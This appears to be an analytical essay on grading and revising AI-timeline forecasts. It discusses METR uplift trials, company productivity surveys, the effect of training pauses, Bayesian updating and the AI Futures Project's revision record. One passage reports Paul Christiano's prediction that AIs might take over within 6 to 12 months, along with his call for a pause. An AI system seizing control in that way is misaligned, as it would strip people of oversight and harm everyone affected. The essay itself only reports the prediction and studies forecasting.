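Uplift is closer to the quantity takeoff models need, and a randomised trial can measure it directly. In early 2025 METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers. It chose at random which of their 246 tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took 19% longer, an uplift of about 0.84. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

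In its follow-up, which found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, METR had trouble recruiting developers who expected AI to help them. This problem will probably get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Self-reports from AI companies avoid the problem but have no comparison group.

| Evidence | Design | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Random assignment of 246 tasks | 0.84 |
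| METR follow-up | Developers working with and without newer tools | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Survey of heavy users of its coding tool | 1.25 (median) |
| Anthropic, by February 2026 | Survey of technical staff | 2 (median) |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Internal survey | 4 (geometric mean) |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Informal polls and interviews with users of its best internal model | about 12 (average) |

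The Anthropic figures are not directly comparable over time because the respondents and the kind of average changed. The October figure also covers people's work in general, while the earlier ones cover coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that a twofold coding uplift implies a much smaller uplift for AI software research as a whole, because compute still limits how fast experiments can run.

The AI Futures Project recognises that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that the growth rate is still informative unless the bias has been increasing. This is true if staff overstate (uplift − 1) by a constant factor. If they overstate uplift itself by a constant factor, correcting for it changes the growth rate a lot. The reported rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months means that (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. If both reports were 20% too high, the true values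 would be 1.04 and 3.33, and the doubling time would be 1.2 months. If staff overestimated by as much as the developers in METR's trial, the first value would be below 1, so (uplift − 1) would start out negative and have no doubling time.

The October polls have a similar weakness as evidence about compute bottlenecks. If research labour rose 12-fold, the equal-weight formula gives a speed-up of 1.8 when labour and compute are complements and 5 when they are substitutes. METR's estimate of about 2 would then favour a bottleneck. But if staff overstated their productivity fourfold, the real increase was threefold, and the formula gives 1.5 for complements and 1.9 for substitutes. Both are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

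OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which may be harder to exaggerate. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that is equally productive with 60% of its people has an uplift of 1.7. In a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute. These trades were hypothetical, but asking about them regularly would produce a useful record.

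An overestimated starting level, like the one that lowered AI 2027's grade for uplift, distorts the pace by different amounts at different dates. Suppose forecasters put (uplift − 1) at 0.4 when the true value was 0.1, and predicted correctly that it would double every five months. Reality starts two doublings behind and stays exactly ten months behind, but the pace multiplier changes:

| Months since the forecast | Pace |
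|---|---|
| 12 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 0.83 |

Graders can score the starting level and the growth rate separately so that readers don't mistake the rising pace for accelerating progress. A wrong starting level makes the predicted dates ten months too early, but it doesn't justify slowing the rest of the forecast.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Even with accurate measurements, it may be unclear whether a forecast failed. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The supplementary materials for its earlier forecasts implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some of them explicitly assumed no slowdown. A grader therefore can't tell whether an older date was meant to allow for such slowdowns.

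The new condition is clearer, but companies had already begun to break it. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported another OpenAI pause, to last until the company was confident in additional safeguards.

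If one of these pauses stops progress for two weeks, it should delay the Automated Coder by about two weeks, or less if the company keeps building data centres and developing ideas in the meantime. A defender of the forecast could therefore blame the pauses for a short delay past November 2027, the median date Kokotajlo gave in August, but not for a miss of a year. A lasting restriction on training compute could explain a miss that large, because its effect builds up.

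Smaller departures from full-speed development are harder to judge. OpenAI says that the documented working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved to that work. This might have slowed the development of more capable AI, or it might have been necessary for safely using AI agents in research. No company goes as fast as it technically could in every respect, so without an agreed threshold for what counts as a slowdown, a forecaster can always blame one for a failed prediction.

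Forecasters can prevent this by recording several things when they publish:

- which events break the condition, such as a pause of more than a month at the leading company or a legal limit on training compute, and who decides whether they have occurred;
- how much delay each kind of event excuses;
- the probability that the condition will hold;
- a second forecast of what will actually happen, with slowdowns included.

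The last two are connected. If the milestone has a 50% chance by some date when the condition holds and a 20% chance when it doesn't, and the condition has a 60% chance of holding, the overall probability is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

The 38% can always be checked against events, but the 50% only if its condition holds. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked for regular forecasts about governance and policy to go with the technical ones.

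A forecaster can also predict relationships that a pause doesn't affect, such as how much uplift AI provides at a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Climate scientists do something similar when they check predictions of warming per unit of forcing. The AI Futures Project can already partly account for a pause, because the August version of its model simulates the leading company's training run and can represent policies that reduce compute. After a pause, the forecasters could put the actual compute into the archived model and see how much of the forecast error remains.

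A forecast that assumes no slowdown may itself cause one. 80,000 Hours describes a threshold that Anthropic has set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. A forecast that the company will soon reach this threshold gives it a reason to move staff to security now, which could delay the predicted progress.

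Forecasters can also influence companies. Paul Christiano, whom Mother Jones identifies as an OpenAI board member, predicted after METR's report that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, and notes that a pause would lengthen timelines. A prediction of rapid progress could also shorten timelines if investors or governments read it as a reason to hurry.

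If a warning led governments to stop large training runs in 2027, a forecast of takeoff in 2028 would not come true, but it would be unfair to count that as an ordinary miss. The pause would not be evidence that the forecast was right either, because governments can act on a mistaken forecast as easily as on a correct one, and nobody would see what would have happened without the pause.

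## Revising a forecast as evidence arrives

New evidence can change a forecast's inputs, or it can change how much the forecaster trusts the model. When two models compete, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in trust:

new odds on A = old odds on A × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under model A divided by its probability under model B. Suppose a forecaster trusts both models equally, then observes something three times as likely under A as under B. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so A now has 75% of the weight. Three such observations multiply the odds by 27 and raise A's weight to 96%, but only if they are independent. If all three come from the same fact, such as one strong AI raising three benchmark scores, A's weight can be as low as 75%.

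Even an impressive observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 if both models predicted it equally well, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. In August 2026 a reader asked Lifland and colleagues whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced their forecast. It hadn't, because their model already assumes that more powerful AIs will keep arriving every few months. An AI much stronger than the model predicted would still have been a reason to revise the forecast.

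Some evidence has a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expect automated research soon. The forecasters reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. The evidence is weak because some researchers would probably be this optimistic even if no Automated Coder were coming by then.

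### How much one surprising report should count

The 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's November report was harder to reconcile with the AI Futures Model, because it had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive August version.

Suppose a forecaster had put 90% of the weight on the AI Futures Model and 10% on a rival that gave such a speed-up a 40% chance. If the speed-up were certain, the likelihood ratio would be 10 in the rival's favor, and the rival's weight would rise to 53%. But METR could be wrong. Suppose it would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time when it was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't. The report would then have a probability of 44% under the rival and 22% under the AI Futures Model, and the rival's weight would rise only to 18%. The possibility of error matters this much because the AI Futures Model gave a real speed-up such a low probability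 that, if the model is right, METR's report is probably wrong.

The 80% and 20% are invented, and the redactions in METR's report make the real values hard to estimate. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

Lifland and colleagues instead kept the model and its input distributions but discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate, which is Bayesian updating within a model. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because progress in those runs was accelerating less than in most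 runs that matched only the November estimate.

Filtering can't correct the model's equations, and if they are wrong, the few runs that survive may match the observation for the wrong reasons. The forecasters also looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these relied on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

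### The medians from 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its headline milestone twice since it published AI 2027, so each forecast date needs a label saying which milestone it refers to. The table gives the forecasters' overall judgments.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for the intelligence explosion) | 2030 |
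| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In the December 2025 model, the superhuman coder arrived about a year after the Automated Coder, so comparing the first two rows directly understates how far the forecast moved. The change in the last row is also bigger than it seems. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was around the end of 2028, and Lifland's was about 2030.

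The models' dates differ from these judgments. In April 2025 the two versions of the timelines model gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, while Lifland said 2030.

Newspapers confused several of these numbers in January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the Guardian and others for comparing 2027, the year the forecasters had previously considered most likely, with the new model's date. The newspapers also attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The project admits it hadn't reported its old medians prominently, and it has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

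Until November, new evidence did little to narrow the gap between the two forecasters. Their medians for the Automated Coder were about two and a half years apart in December 2025 and a little over two years apart in August 2026. When a reader pointed out the lack of convergence, Lifland called it somewhat concerning. Evidence brings two forecasts closer only if the forecasters had expected different evidence, and these two differ mostly in what they expect in later years.

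### What caused each revision

A forecast date can move because of new data or because of changes in equations, definitions or judgment. The December 2025 remodelling is the best documented case. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model's date for the superhuman coder was January 2027 if growth in the time horizon was superexponential, or September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model's date is December 2031, which is later by almost five years in the first case and 3.25 years in the second. The published range of three to five years therefore comes from the choice of old version, not from uncertainty about the new one.

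AI Futures Project divides the five-year shift by cause. The last column sorts the causes into kinds.

| Change | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other changes to inputs | 0.4 years | Mostly judgment |
| Smaller speed-up from early AI, including diminishing returns | 2 years | Equations, partly a bug |
| Slower projected growth of compute and workforce | 1 year | Judgment about the future |
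| Compute for experiments added to the model | 1 year | Equations |

New data account for only about an eighth of the shift. Even that share depends on the choice of measure, because the calculation left out the 50% horizon, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had done well.

The forecasters' judgments moved less than the model's forecast did. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and more than half of that shift came by August, before the new model existed. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the old model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. He moved to 2035 in November because of the new model's early results.

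In April 2026, the forecasters adopted METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. At a horizon of 1.5 hours, three working years is 12 doublings away and one working year is 10.4. If every doubling takes equally long, the wait falls from 66 months to 42. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine months of that 24-month reduction, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's published median moved by only about 18 months, probably because later doublings take less time in his model.

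Opus 4.6 raised the measured horizon and also led Kokotajlo to lower the required one. Making both changes is legitimate if the model was more useful than expected from its horizon, but it counts the same abilities twice if Kokotajlo was impressed by those METR had already measured.

The August 2026 revision mixed all four kinds of cause. The forecasters added two ways of setting the Automated Coder requirement and began to forecast what would happen at the fastest technically feasible speed. Removing any allowance for slowdowns would bring a date forward without new evidence, so readers can't tell how much of Kokotajlo's roughly seven-month shift reflects faster progress. Lifland also raised two inputs for research taste because of a P-Zero Research evaluation that AI Futures Project describes as forthcoming, so outsiders couldn't check that evidence at the time.

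In November the main cause was new data, from METR's report.

### Predictable revisions

Forecasters who expect next month's evidence to raise their probability on average should raise it today. In a coherent forecast, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to an Automated Coder by 2029 and expects a report that is equally likely to move this to 60% or to 20%. The average is 40%, so the forecast is coherent. If both possible results would raise the probability, the forecast should already be above 40%.

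This rule constrains only the average revision, so a revision in one direction can be more likely than one in the other. A forecaster at 40% can have an 80% chance of rising to 45% if there is a 20% chance of falling to 20%, because the larger size of the fall offsets its lower probability.

The rule also doesn't apply to medians, which tend to move later as time passes without an arrival. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to an Automated Coder by January 2027. If none has arrived by then and he has learned nothing else, his median will move from November 2027 to his old 55th percentile, which is three or four months later if his probability is spread evenly between his published percentiles. A test for predictable revisions should therefore use the probability of arrival by a fixed date.

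Kokotajlo came close to breaking the rule in December 2025, when he planned to revise his forecast within one to three months and expected his private information to make his timelines somewhat shorter. The next revision did move his median earlier. He may have needed time to analyse the information, but the December forecast should already have included the average change he expected.

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster reacts too little to each piece of evidence. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021. Five revisions moved it to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time.

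Kokotajlo's forecast dates for AGI moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, later four times up to January 2026, and earlier three times since. The direction changed only twice in eleven revisions. If directions were random, two or fewer changes would happen about 5% of the time. However, one of the revisions was only from "around 2030" to December 2030, and leaving it out raises the figure to 9%. The early medians are rough reconstructions, and the one from November 2020 was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

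The three revisions towards earlier dates in 2026 are even weaker evidence, because three revisions all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. If a forecaster who reacts too slowly moves in one particular direction 70% of the time, telling this apart from 50% with reasonable reliability takes about 47 revisions, or nearly 12 years of quarterly updates.

The size of revisions provides more information. If a forecaster keeps revising the probability of an event until the answer is known, the squared changes should on average add up to

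p × (1 − p)

where p is the starting probability. From 50%, this is 0.25. Someone who creeps from 50% to 100% in five equal steps has a total of only 0.05, and someone who swings between 40% and 60% ten times has already reached 0.4. Either can happen by luck on one question. Over many questions, low totals suggest that the forecaster reacts too little, and high totals suggest overreaction.

After the November report, thezvi criticized many forecasters for making updates they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress. He adds that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before the report, had given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. This criticism is fair to anyone who still held the August probabilities in October, because a reader of the system card could have guessed the direction of the next revision.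 Company statements deserve less weight than METR's report, though, because companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. He also says he had already made his own large updates. A dated forecast with probabilities would let readers compare his record with those of the forecasters he criticizes.

### Whether moving the date makes a forecast unfalsifiable

A forecaster's latest prediction alone can't show whether they always predict AGI in five years. Between February 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's expected wait for AGI grew from about three and a half years to five, which could look like a retreat from a failing prediction.

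The forecasters can reply that evidence should move a forecast earlier or later, and theirs has moved both ways. A forecaster who had kept Kokotajlo's 2018 median of about 2070 would have been consistent but would have ignored all the evidence since then.

A forecast can still fail after it is revised if the old version is kept. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 until early 2025. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a grader can penalise his forecasts for the full two years he held that median, despite the later revision. Revising changes only the score from then on. The charge that a forecast can't fail is justified when forecasters delete old versions, never gave probabilities, or change the milestone as its date approaches.

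Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 shows the problem with forecasts that don't state a probability. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt notes that some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50% and others don't. He expected the prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027, but warned that it could take longer to tell if the company kept its most powerful AIs to itself.

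In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He had thought it plausible that progress in 2025 would be very fast, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August, but it was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. He also saw a reasonable case for raising the probability of automation by 2033, because the year's results made METR's trend more trustworthy, though he thought other evidence outweighed this. Steady progress can make both very early and very late dates less likely, which a single median can't show.

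### A record that makes revisions checkable

With old versions saved, forecasters can keep the causes of a revision apart by publishing four dates for the same milestone:

| Forecast | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|
| Old model with old data | |
| Old model with new data | Effect of new data |
| New model with new data | Effect of changed equations and inputs |
| Overall judgment | Effect of adjustments by hand |

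When the forecasters redefine a milestone, they publish dates for both the old and new definitions once, so that readers can connect the two series. Small discrepancies also matter. The December 2025 post gives Lifland's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2032, but the April update gives his previous median as early 2032. A saved version of the forecast would show whether he revised it in between.

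The dates alone would still leave out much of the reasoning. A commenter on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* wanted forecasters to explain where they now disagree with their earlier views. The commenter's own median barely moved during 2025, even though they had come to think some kinds of AGI were more likely and others less likely.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt says he had expected the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long. Because he states which belief was wrong, readers can judge whether the change in his forecast follows from it.

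Forecasters should also say in advance what would change their minds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named three indicators: time horizons, revenue and uplift. The February 2026 grading of AI 2027 covered the same three. Faster benchmark progress would shorten his timelines. So would AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026, while growth of twofold or less would lengthen them. He also planned to refit the model if a reliable uplift trend appeared. When a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how sensitive the forecasts were to future events, the answer was again time horizons, uplift studies and revenue.

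These commitments give the direction of each forecast revision but not its size. They also leave unclear which company's revenue counts and how to interpret growth between twofold and fourfold. Revenue was already growing about 4.1-fold a year in December, so it would reach the upper threshold if the trend continued. Kokotajlo could still treat that as evidence for earlier dates if he had expected growth to slow.

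The table below is an example of a fuller commitment. It starts with equal weights on a fast-takeoff and a slow-takeoff model. The probabilities are invented, but the horizon threshold is the April 2025 model's value for the end of 2026 if events follow AI 2027. The uplift threshold is the three-number model's value for January 2027.

| Indicator at the end of 2026 | Probability under fast model | Probability under slow model | Weight on fast model if it happens | Weight if it doesn't |
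|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of three working weeks or more | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Leading company's revenue up at least fourfold in 2026 | 70% | 35% | 67% | 32% |
| Coding uplift of 3 or more in a randomised trial | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

If a forecaster fills in the last two columns with Bayes' rule, the expected weight after the evidence arrives equals the starting weight. The horizon indicator has a 30% chance of being met, which would raise the weight from 50% to 83%, and a 70% chance of being missed, which would lower it to 36%. These average to 50% when weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster therefore can't treat success as strong evidence and failure as no evidence.

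The forecaster can't simply multiply the three updates, because a strong coding AI would raise horizons, revenue and uplift at once. The forecaster could instead give probabilities for combinations of the three indicators, or update on only one indicator and keep the others as checks.

Forecasters can still depart from the table if something unforeseen happens, such as a company meeting the revenue threshold by buying a rival, but they would have to explain why. Readers could then see whether the exceptions always favoured the same conclusion.

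An indicator can also become unavailable before its date. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would practically give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because it is so expensive to build long tasks and time people doing them. METR then changed its tasks in November 2026, less than two months before the date for the horizon in the table. The commitment should therefore include a replacement measure, or a rule that the indicator lapses and the weights stay unchanged.
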